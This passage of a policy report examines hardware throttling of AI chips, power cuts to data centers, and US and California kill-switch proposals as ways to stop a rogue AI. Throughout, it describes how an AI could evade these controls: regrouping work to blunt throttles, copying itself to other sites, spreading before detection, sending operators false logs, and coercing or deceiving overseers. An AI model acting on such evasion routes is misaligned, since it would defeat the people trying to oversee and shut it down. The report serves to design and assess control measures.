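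An AI chip does its arithmetic in many cores. Each core has a small local memory, and they all share a larger cache, which holds recently used data so that the cores don't have to wait for the slower main memory. Three of the four controls reduce the size of the shared cache, its bandwidth (the data it can send per second) or the cores' access to their local memory. The fourth makes the cache slower to respond. The table gives the results at the strongest setting, which leaves one eighth of the resource or, for the delay control, makes the cache take eight times as long to respond. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

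| Control | Drop in prefill performance | Drop in decode performance | Cycles until prefill speed settles | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 | 5,120 |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% | – | 10,680 |
| Cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 | 10,400 |
| Local memory access | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 | None |

An 80% drop means the work takes five times as long. Shrinking the cache slows prefill because the cores reuse the same data many times and must go back to main memory for whatever no longer fits. A longer delay hardly slows prefill, since the cores have other calculations to do while they wait. Decode has few other calculations, so the delay leaves the cores idle.

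None of the four controls has a large effect on both phases. If an AI spent a tenth of its running time on prefill and the rest on decode, cutting prefill speed by 80% would make the whole job take only 1.4 times as long, while the same cut to decode speed would make it take 4.6 times as long. The effect also depends on how many tokens the chip processes together. In Ma and Forzani's tests, the delay control worked on small batches and the other three on large ones, with the crossover between about 500 and 1,000 tokens. An AI that scheduled its own work could therefore weaken a single control by regrouping its requests. Overseers could apply several controls at once, but most pairs slow the chip less than their separate effects combined.

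The study set aside one control that does slow both phases. Reducing the clock speed of the chip's internal network to one eighth slowed prefill by 87% and decode by 59%. Ma and Forzani dropped this control because it affects the chip's operation more broadly. People trying to restrain a dangerous AI might accept that broader effect. AI chips already have circuits for adjusting their clocks.

All four controls together would need little hardware, about 26,000 flip-flops plus some simple logic and whatever circuits check that an order to slow down is genuine. They would act almost immediately. Even 80,000 cycles last only about 57 microseconds at the A100's speed of 1,410 MHz. The study gives this as about 50 milliseconds, which does not match its own figures. Shrinking the cache takes longest because data already in the closed-off part stay usable until new data replace them.

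### How far to trust the simulation

The results come from Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a chip cycle by cycle. Ma and Forzani used it to run the main calculations of three language models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They used a real A100 chip only to check how these calculations load the hardware, and did not throttle the A100.

Accel-Sim's estimates of running time can be far off. In *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025), they differed from the times on a real Nvidia chip by at least 100% on 10 of 143 test programs, and by 543% in the worst case. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Accel-Sim's newest version had an average error of about 40% on language-model operations, rising to 57% on the operations most sensitive to memory. Some of this error in total running time should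 cancel out when a throttled run is compared with an unthrottled one, but all four controls act on the memory system, where the simulator is least accurate. The finding that cache size matters for prefill and delay for decode is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 80%.

Ma and Forzani expect the same pattern on newer chips, which still depend on a shared cache and local memory. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (Pan, An and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. When the older Accel-Sim simulator was adapted to resemble an H100, it misjudged matrix calculations by 46% because it did not model the circuits that move data on that chip. The paper's own version reduces the average error on the H100 to 13.5%, so other researchers could use it to repeat the throttling tests.

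A simulation like this can't show whether an attacker could bypass the finished circuits or whether a slower AI would do less harm. The study also covers only running models, not training them.

### The case against all-or-nothing shutdown

Ma and Forzani argue that a full shutdown suits a threat that is certain and severe, but people will often be unsure what an AI intends, so they want a response that people can match to their degree of suspicion. They also object that a shutdown stops everything else on the chip and creates a single point of failure. The objection about a single point of failure applies less to Petrie's thousands of separate blocks, and a throttle also needs some circuit to receive and check the order.

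To show that throttling spares other work, the researchers ran six ordinary programs for scientific computing, graphics and similar tasks. Deep cuts slowed these programs far less than the language models, except for one scientific program that relies on local memory. Switching off cores slowed nearly everything. But the cache controls cannot target one language model and spare another. If a hospital's AI assistant shared a chip with a misbehaving AI, both would slow down. The people who depend most on AI would therefore benefit little, unless operators kept the two models on separate cores and throttled only the misbehaving model's cores through their local memory.

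The study assumes that neither the AI nor a human attacker with physical access can alter the chip's hardware, and that no software can reach the controls. It therefore leaves out tampering and supply-chain corruption, two of the hardest problems for any shutdown mechanism. It also leaves open how anyone would detect misbehavior. An outside authority's order to slow down would be as easy to block as a stop command, unless the chip ran slowly by default and needed a valid license to speed up.

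An AI on throttled chips could take longer on the same work or switch to a smaller, weaker model, and Ma and Forzani would welcome either. They doubt that it could recover much speed by rewriting its software, because the programs they tested already adapt to the hardware. But it could look for more chips, since five chips at a fifth of their normal speed do as much work as one at full speed. It could also still carry out harmful acts that take very little computing, such as sending a stolen password to an accomplice.

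Overseers who control a data center may not need special circuits to slow an AI, because they can give it fewer chips. Ansari lists restricting a customer's allocation as one measure cloud companies can take. Throttling inside the chip would matter more if the overseers were far away or the AI had gained control of the software that allocates chips.

### Whether people would slow an AI they would not stop

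In the earlier model, humans who gain b = 10 per period from the AI, with D = 0.9, tolerate harm of up to 14 per period if a shutdown would cost them 40. Suppose they can instead run the AI at half speed for good. They lose a share x of its benefit, the harm d falls by a share y, and the change causes a one-time disruption cost k. Slowing the AI is better than doing nothing when

(yd − xb)/(1 − D) > k,

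and the largest harm per period that humans will tolerate before slowing it is

[xb + (1 − D)k]/y.

All the numbers below are invented.

| Response | x | y | k | Harm tolerated per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | 1 | 1 | 40 | 14 |
| Half speed, all effects in proportion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 14 |
| Half speed, users give up their least valuable uses first | 0.3 | 0.5 | 8 | 7.6 |
| The same, but the AI protects its breach | 0.3 | 0.2 | 8 | 19 |

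If the benefit, the harm and the disruption all shrink by half, people have no more reason to slow the AI than to stop it. A slowdown becomes more credible when people can keep the uses they value most, as a hospital might keep its diagnostic work and drop automated letters. They would then slow the AI over harm of 8 per period, which would not justify even a shutdown that caused no disruption. But the AI may choose what to give up, and if it spends most of its remaining computing time on the breach and lets the service suffer, people have less reason to slow it than to shut it down.

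The threatened loss must also be large enough to deter the AI. Suppose the AI would lose 100 units of value from a shutdown and 30 from a slowdown, and it thinks humans would carry out a shutdown with probability 0.1 and a slowdown with probability 0.8. Its expected loss is then 10 under the shutdown threat and 24 under the slowdown threat. Only the slowdown threat would deter a breach worth 15 to the AI. Neither would deter a breach worth 50, although the shutdown threat would if the AI were certain that humans would carry it out.

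Overseers who slow an AI's chips can still threaten to shut them down. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* makes a similar argument about war in its chapter *The strategy of limited retaliation* (1990), where an adversary who has suffered a limited punishment still has something to lose, which may restrain its response. But people use mild sanctions more readily. Powell (1989), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, found in a formal model that smaller nuclear options may make a nuclear exchange more likely. Overseers would probably slow chips more often than they would shut them down, including on suspicions that turned out to be wrong, and each mistake would weaken their assurance to a well-behaved AI that it won't be punished.

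### Making the threat in small steps

Schelling's advice to divide a large threat into smaller ones suits a control that can slow chips by different amounts. People have an extra reason to accept the losses from the first few cuts in chip speed, because each cut teaches the AI what to expect.

The preparations for a single act of sabotage can often be divided into steps, even though the act itself cannot. In Schelling's example, a man who means to kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes toward the dog. Overseers could likewise slow an AI each time it collected a password it did not need or tried to copy itself to another machine.

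The AI must be able to recognize each cut as a punishment. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for postwar Europe, announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. Schelling judged the plan implausible because the agency had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterward whether a country's aid had been raised or lowered. An AI whose computing time rises and falls with customer demand would have the same trouble telling a punishment from a drop in demand, so its operators would need to state its normal speed in advance.

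Dividing a threat can also mean giving up less at the final step. In *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, Bebchuk (1996) explains how a plaintiff can credibly threaten a lawsuit that would cost them more than they could win. Suppose a suit is worth 100 and costs each side 140, paid in two installments of 70. After the first installment, the plaintiff would spend another 70 to win 100, so the threat to continue is credible. The plaintiff would then accept anything above 30 to settle, and the defendant would pay up to 170. If they settle at the midpoint, the plaintiff gets 100 after spending 70. In *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996), Bebchuk adds that dividing the costs may help the plaintiff and can never hurt.

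Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, reply that this result depends heavily on the bargaining game Bebchuk assumed. If the two sides take turns making offers, the outside-option principle prevents the plaintiff from gaining a settlement in this way. Whichever account of bargaining is right, slowing the chips could make a later shutdown less disruptive. It might lead hospitals and companies to restore manual procedures, which would still be in place if people later had to stop the AI altogether.

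Cramton and Tracy argue in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* that unions often do better by pressuring a company while their members keep working than by calling a strike. Similarly, people who slow an AI instead of shutting it down keep part of what it provides during the dispute.

### When gradual cuts give the AI time to respond

The record of economic sanctions is less encouraging. Elliott and Hufbauer's *Sanctions* reviews 116 cases and concludes that countries should usually impose sanctions quickly and comprehensively, because tightening them slowly gives the target time to find other suppliers and allies. Rhodesia's government held out against gradual sanctions for more than a decade. Successful sanctions cost the target an average of 2.4% of its national output and lasted 2.9 years, while failed ones cost 1.0% and lasted 8 years. The difference in length is only weak evidence that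 speed helps, since governments tend to lift sanctions once they have worked. Elliott and Hufbauer also found that sanctions work best when they cost the sender little. People who depend on an AI may find it hard to slow its chips quickly and sharply while keeping their own losses small.

The AI can tell from the first cut that more may follow. Suppose overseers lower its speed by 10 percentage points a week, starting with a cut to 90% and reaching 20% in the eighth week. Over those eight weeks, it could do as much work as in 4.4 weeks at full speed, compared with 1.6 if they had cut it to 20% immediately. If it needed two full-speed weeks to set up copies on other chips, it would finish in about two and a half weeks under the gradual plan and ten under the immediate one.

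Schelling noted that someone under threat can respond by hurrying the forbidden act, or by doing enough of it that he can no longer turn back. An AI that expected further slowdowns would have reason to do the same while it was still fast. Slowing the chips in small steps therefore works best when the AI has no other hardware to run on and overseers can quickly undo its violation, such as by taking back computing time it was not meant to use. If the AI could use the delay to copy itself elsewhere or win over the people who control its chips, slowing the chips all at once would leave it less time to do so.

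## Cutting power to a data center and who may order it

Cutting power to AI chips seems technically possible today because they all need electricity, whereas engineers would first have to build license checks and throttling circuits into new chips or firmware. However, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power fast enough.

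A report by Colgan and colleagues, from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, identifies five ways an order to cut power to a data center could fail. For example, the building where the AI runs may be hard to find, backup generators may keep it powered, and it may be unclear who has the legal authority to give the order. If private companies will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues expect a court order to be the realistic route. They consider cutting a site off from the grid a weak backstop at best.

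### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in a sequence that ends with the least precise and most costly. In the table, the deployer is the company that puts the AI to use, and a colocation operator is a company that rents space and power to other firms for their computers.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
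| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud company | The AI holds passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on hardware the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
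| 5. Compel others to disconnect it from networks | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Officials must reach many private companies and block every path, with legal powers that are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The first two steps have already shown weaknesses. Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents in tests may have been able to get around monitoring, and that agents have obtained and used credentials their operators did not know about.

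The fifth step becomes much harder if the AI has spread beyond one site. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer considered shutting down the global internet to stop a rogue AI that had copied itself around the world. He expected that this would not fully work, because the internet has so many alternative routes, and that it would severely damage essential services.

Grid disconnection matters only if the earlier steps fail. The developer may refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to act. The AI may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. Officials cannot treat these four failures as independent. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause them by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, or by falsifying the records that would alarm them. An AI trying to avoid shutdown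 would aim for all four at once. If each failure had a 10% chance, the chance of all four occurring together could therefore be higher than the 1 in 10,000 expected if they were independent.

### When a power cut would help

Colgan and colleagues concentrate on a middle range of cases, in which a moderately capable system runs on hardware that people can identify and no developer can shut down the software. They do so because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency, and because an agent that can move to new computers faster than people can find it and issue an order would probably survive a power cut.

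In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data center. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It also starts extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs.

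Almost every party in this example could lawfully switch something off, but the firm doesn't know that it should, and the developer has no switch. The data center operator has one but sees what looks like a paying customer.

Finding the site can also be difficult. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run an AI are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Axios adds that the strongest systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not stop them. An agent running on rented machines in four buildings would keep working if officials found and cut power to only three of the buildings.

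In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing immediately in resilience so that the AI has fewer systems to attack. Power cuts belong with the first kind because they are useful only while the AI depends on a few known buildings. An AI that understood this would have a reason to spread to other sites before doing anything people would notice.

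### What happens when the grid connection fails

Data centers are designed to survive a power failure because their customers pay for uninterrupted service. When grid power fails, batteries take over almost instantly and usually last for minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. The generators then power the building until their fuel runs out. Cooling also has to restart, because densely packed AI chips can overheat within minutes without it. Overheated chips slow down or switch off to prevent damage, so an operator could also turn off the cooling to stop them, at some risk to the hardware.

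Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Data centers can also leave the grid without anyone disconnecting them. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia caused six brief voltage drops in 82 seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the grid, found that data centers drawing a combined 1,500 megawatts or so switched themselves to backup power, which was meant to keep their chips running. Many of their protection systems count disturbances and, after several in quick succession, keep the data center on backup until staff reconnect it by hand.

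The Virginia fault also shows why utilities could not disconnect many large sites at once without preparation. Power stations were suddenly producing 1,500 megawatts that nobody was using, so voltage and frequency on the grid rose, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. If officials wanted to cut off an AI running in several large data centers, grid operators would need warning so they could reduce generation at the same time. Warning more people would make the AI more likely to learn of the plan.

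How long a site can last on its generators depends on its fuel and its load. A diesel generator burns very roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour, so

hours of running = gallons stored / (70 × load in megawatts).

A hypothetical 50-megawatt data center with 168,000 gallons of fuel in its tanks burns 3,500 gallons an hour at full load, so it can run for 48 hours. It can last much longer if it switches off some of its computers.

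| Load kept running | Fuel burned per hour | Time until the tanks are empty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 megawatts | 3,500 gallons | 2 days |
| 25 megawatts | 1,750 gallons | 4 days |
| 5 megawatts | 350 gallons | 20 days |

Five megawatts could power about 3,000 H100 chips with their servers and cooling, which is enough to run many copies of a large language model. An AI that had gained control of the building's software could switch off everyone else's machines and keep its own running for almost three weeks. (This assumes that the operator can turn off unneeded generators, since a generator wastes fuel at low load.)

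Fuel deliveries would extend these times. A 7,500-gallon road tanker adds about two hours at full load, so the site would need eleven tankers a day to run indefinitely. Police could turn the tankers back fairly easily, but the fuel already in the site's tanks would last two days.

Cutting grid power to this site would leave the AI with about two days of backup power, similar to a two-day chip license that nobody renews. But a chip can enforce the end of its license, whereas the people who cut the power have to guess how much fuel remains and how much load the AI will shed to make it last.

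### Getting the operator to do it

Someone inside the building can stop the chips much faster. Staff can open the circuit breakers between the backup supply and the computers, so that neither batteries nor generators can keep the computers running. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button for fires, which also disconnects the batteries. Staff can also switch off one customer's racks and leave the rest running, which a utility cannot do.

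Suppose a judge could issue an order within a day. An order to the operator of the imaginary site would stop the AI after about one day. Ordering the electric utility to cut the grid connection would take about three days, because the generators would run for two days after the cut. Cutting the grid connection is quicker only if the operator would resist the court for longer than the fuel would last, or if the utility could act without waiting for a court.

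The two methods also differ in the model from the first section (with b = 10 and D = 0.9). Suppose a shutdown by the operator works 90% of the time and causes a disruption of 15, while a grid cut works half the time and causes a disruption of 40 because other customers in the building also lose service. If failed attempts cause no further loss, people would tolerate harm of up to 11.7 per period before asking the operator to act, and up to 18 before cutting the grid connection. These invented numbers illustrate why a threat to cut the grid connection adds little if the AI expects the operator to refuse.

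An AI could try to make the operator refuse an order to cut power. It might have leverage as the operator's largest customer, or it might persuade the operator that the order was forged. Colgan and colleagues also warn that it could compromise the computer systems that would carry the order. Staff can avoid this problem by opening a breaker by hand, if they receive the order through a channel they trust. Operators could agree on such a channel in advance and practice using it, as they do with fire drills.

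### When the data center has its own power station

New data centers increasingly generate their own electricity because the grid cannot connect them quickly enough. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines. It also cites the insurance broker Howden's estimate that up to 58% of data centers' power demand would have to come from other sources if the industry kept expanding at its current rate without using more of the grid.

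A utility cannot switch off a site that doesn't use its power. If the site generates its own power from gas, the nearest equivalent is closing the pipeline valve, which involves another company with its own contracts and legal duties. A site that relied entirely on gas might stop sooner than one with diesel tanks, because it would have little stored fuel. Operators may store diesel or keep a grid connection to cover this weakness. A site with both gas turbines and a grid connection keeps running unless officials cut both, and even then it may still have batteries and diesel.

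Companies build these power stations for commercial reasons, but the stations can weaken the exit option without any AI planning it. Regulators could reduce this effect by requiring a manual disconnect behind every power source when they approve a large site. They could also require the owner to record who operates each part of the site, which would help identify the right building.

### Switches meant for power shortages

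Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025) requires customers that connect after 2025 and draw 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator, through their utility, reduce or stop their supply when a shortage forces emergency blackouts. Before blackouts become necessary, the grid operator can tell these customers to use less power or run their own backup generators.

The second choice makes the law much less useful for stopping an AI. Texas wants to free electricity for homes and hospitals, and a data center that switches to diesel frees as much as one that shuts down. The law creates a way to disconnect very large sites from the grid remotely, but it also encourages their owners to prepare to run without the grid.

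Other regions have not even settled the rules for shortages. In late 2025, PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, was considering proposals to require data centers to go without power when supplies ran short. Heatmap's *PJM Warned Against Adding New Data Centers* (2025) reported that PJM's members voted, but no proposal won enough support. PJM's market monitor then asked federal regulators to stop PJM from connecting data centers that it could not reliably serve.

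Federal emergency law is also designed to keep the power on. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order companies to generate, connect and deliver electricity in an emergency. Using this authority to cut off one dangerous customer would be new, and the customer's lawyers would surely argue that Congress never intended it. An AI expecting a shutdown would have reason to doubt that officials would take this legal risk over a moderate breach.

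### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would give officials clearer powers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It would apply only to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Such a system would be covered only if the company operating it offers it to outside customers and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

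Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems running, close accounts and shut the systems down. The rules could also include milder measures, such as slowing a system or reducing its share of computing power. They could include moving whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version, to reduce disruption.

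The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill has four kinds of incident:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms;
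- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission.

Some of these triggers are fairly precise, but the last is much looser because ordinary software faults could also count as pursuing an unintended goal. An AI that caused $90 million in damage would stay below the damage threshold, although it would probably have to deceive someone and could fall under another trigger.

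All four triggers exclude red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the bill might not cover the July breach of the company Hugging Face, since the breach began during an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so the exemption arguably ends when an agent escapes. But the bill might still not cover a model that a company used only internally, because it applies to companies that offer their systems to others.

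#### How fast an order would work

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable", which sets no deadline. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a reconsideration request would not suspend the order.

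In the scenario by Colgan and colleagues, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations over several weeks. If it breaks into 300 in four weeks, or about 11 a day, it would reach another 160 while a company took the full 15 days to report. An official could issue an order sooner based on other evidence, but the agent's false logs would make that evidence hard to get.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. He also fears that companies would do only what the rules required and stop competing on safety. The draft bill is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that the bill was not a hasty reaction to the breach, despite concerns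 reported in the article.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher fine would ruin a company that earned $500 million a year from its system, which is less than $1.4 million a day. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year would take in more each day than the largest fine. It might well obey anyway, because the government could also seek other remedies in court and the company would want to protect its reputation.

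These penalties apply to the company, not the Secretary, who "may" issue an order but doesn't have to. An official who would be blamed for a disruption could always decide that the evidence was still too weak. The bill makes the switch more likely to work once someone orders its use, but the decision to give that order is as open to pressure as before.

At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. He would have another chance in the new Congress, because House Democrats had elected him caucus chair and would control the chamber's agenda.

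### California's proposal

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required an off switch, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two years later, after AI agents from leading companies had broken out of tests and attacked other organizations, Newsom asked for advice on a similar requirement, CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

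The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on September 18, gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to report on whether a "kill switch" for the most advanced models would be feasible and effective, but did not itself require one. Outside organizations would regularly check that the switch worked.

The agency's report recommended that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, 2026) reports that they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. They could therefore act before the damage occurred, whereas the federal bill requires an incident that has already happened. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive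 measure that removed the threat. They would also have to cancel the order once the danger had passed, which would give an AI some assurance that a shutdown would end if it no longer posed a danger.

The state would step in only if the company failed to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Companies would have to show that they could shut down their models, and they would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. At the pace assumed above, the agent in the Brown scenario would break into about 21 more organizations in those 48 hours. The experts also want the state to be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

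None of this is law, and California cannot yet order such a shutdown. Legislators could propose bills once they returned to Sacramento on December 7. Newsom was about to leave office, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature on the recommendations.

### Deciding on a shutdown and carrying it out

Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals settle who may decide to stop an AI but neglect how to do it. This is partly unfair to the federal bill, which would require companies to maintain a working way to stop their models and would let officials verify a shutdown by inspecting the site or examining operating data. But the company would carry out the order. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Homeland Security would get neither direct access to the company's servers nor its own switch. The bill does not mention electricity,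 and it places no duties on data center operators or utilities as such.

In the Brown scenario, the mid-sized firm that runs the agent probably earns far less than $500 million from it, so the Secretary could not send the firm an order. The developer probably earns enough, but it gave up operational control when it licensed the model, and the colocation operator only rents out the building. Homeland Security could close part of this gap in coverage through its rules. It would have to reconsider each year which companies the law covered, considering how developers make their models' weights available. It might also interpret the duty to keep a working off switch to cover licensed copies, so developers could no longer license a model without keeping a way to stop it.

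California's proposal, which appeared about three weeks after the Brown report, gives more practical detail. Al Bayan's *California Moves to Take the AI Off Switch from Companies* (2026, in Arabic) describes shutdown procedures that developers would have to prepare with cloud companies for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent testers would regularly check that models could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. According to the state's report, however, it would be hard to disable models already running on independent outside servers, a situation close to the Brown scenario.

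A law covering that scenario would need to name the data center operator as a possible recipient of an order and protect the operator from lawsuits for obeying it. Without that protection, an operator would bear the loss if it cut off a paying customer by mistake, but could avoid that loss by waiting for a judge. Officials would also need to know which customer's computers to switch off and where the breakers are, which they could find out before any emergency. An AI watching these preparations could see whether anyone had ever practiced a shutdown.

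## The American dispute over tracking and disabling AI chips

Since May 2025, Congress has been debating whether AI chips should carry controls that still work after sale. The lawmakers involved want to keep the chips out of China, and few of their arguments concern AI systems that misbehave. But the debate has shown how companies, officials and foreign buyers react to such controls, and any off switch built into American chips would need their consent.

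The United States restricts exports of its most capable AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by sending chips through other countries. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

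Estimates of the number of smuggled AI chips vary widely. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking, gives a figure of 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion for 2024 alone. Mulligan (2025) wrote of tens of thousands a year in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, long denied that there was a problem.

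### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted two rules (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). The first would make companies check that exported chips were in the locations authorized by their export licenses. The second would stop a chip from starting up if it wasn't properly licensed. Foster acknowledged that the second would be harder to implement.

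Only the first rule went into the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it on May 9, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version six days later. The sponsors named in U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) include Foster and Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following year.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) contains a later draft of the bill. It would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require some means of verifying an advanced chip's location before anyone exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. Companies could comply through on-site inspections, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, or electronic signals. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

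The draft states that it does not require the Secretary to demand features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This wording does not ban kill switches, although supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund read it as an explicit ban. The draft also tells the Secretary to study further ways of preventing unauthorized use and to make chips incorporate any improvements the study identifies. A future Secretary might argue that an off switch was one of them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the original bill named throttling as a possible second-stage measure.

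A House committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Both parties support tracking, and so do some conservative policy analysts. Dorsey (2026) argued for it at the Heritage Foundation in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

The August 2025 draft applies only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. It would add nothing to the chips in American data centers, where people may most want a way to withdraw compute from an American company's AI.

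### How signal delay locates a chip

Satellite positioning signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data center, and smugglers can fake them. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message.

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message it could not have predicted.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key that identifies it and sends the reply back.
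3. The server checks the signature and measures the time between sending and receiving.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can therefore be no more than

300 × t / 2 kilometers

from the server. Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data center in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore receives its reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometers. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

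Critics cited by CSIS say that smugglers could defeat the check with relay servers or artificial delays, especially in a country that controls its own networks. But both methods lengthen the round trip, which makes a chip look farther from the landmark than it is, and a smuggler needs it to look closer. To make it look closer, he would have to break the chip's security, extract its secret key, and answer from another machine near the landmark.

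Slow replies are harder to interpret. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds could come from a chip in China or from one in Malaysia with a poor connection, and officials would have to send someone to look. Some data centers have no outside connection, and large operators rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply doesn't prove smuggling either. Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the check would separate chips that are very likely still in place from those worth investigating, and he expected it to identify the country. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims a precision of about 50 miles (80 kilometers). Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so an error of that size adds only 0.8 milliseconds to the round trip, and a server would have to be close to the chip to measure that reliably.

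The method is cheap because it needs no new chip design. Transformer reports that engineers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100, and IAPS estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and could take as little as six months. Companies would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

Locating a chip does not disable it. A chip found in Shenzhen keeps working until someone removes it or cuts its power, and American officials can do neither there. Officials also cannot tell from a chip's location who is using it. CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

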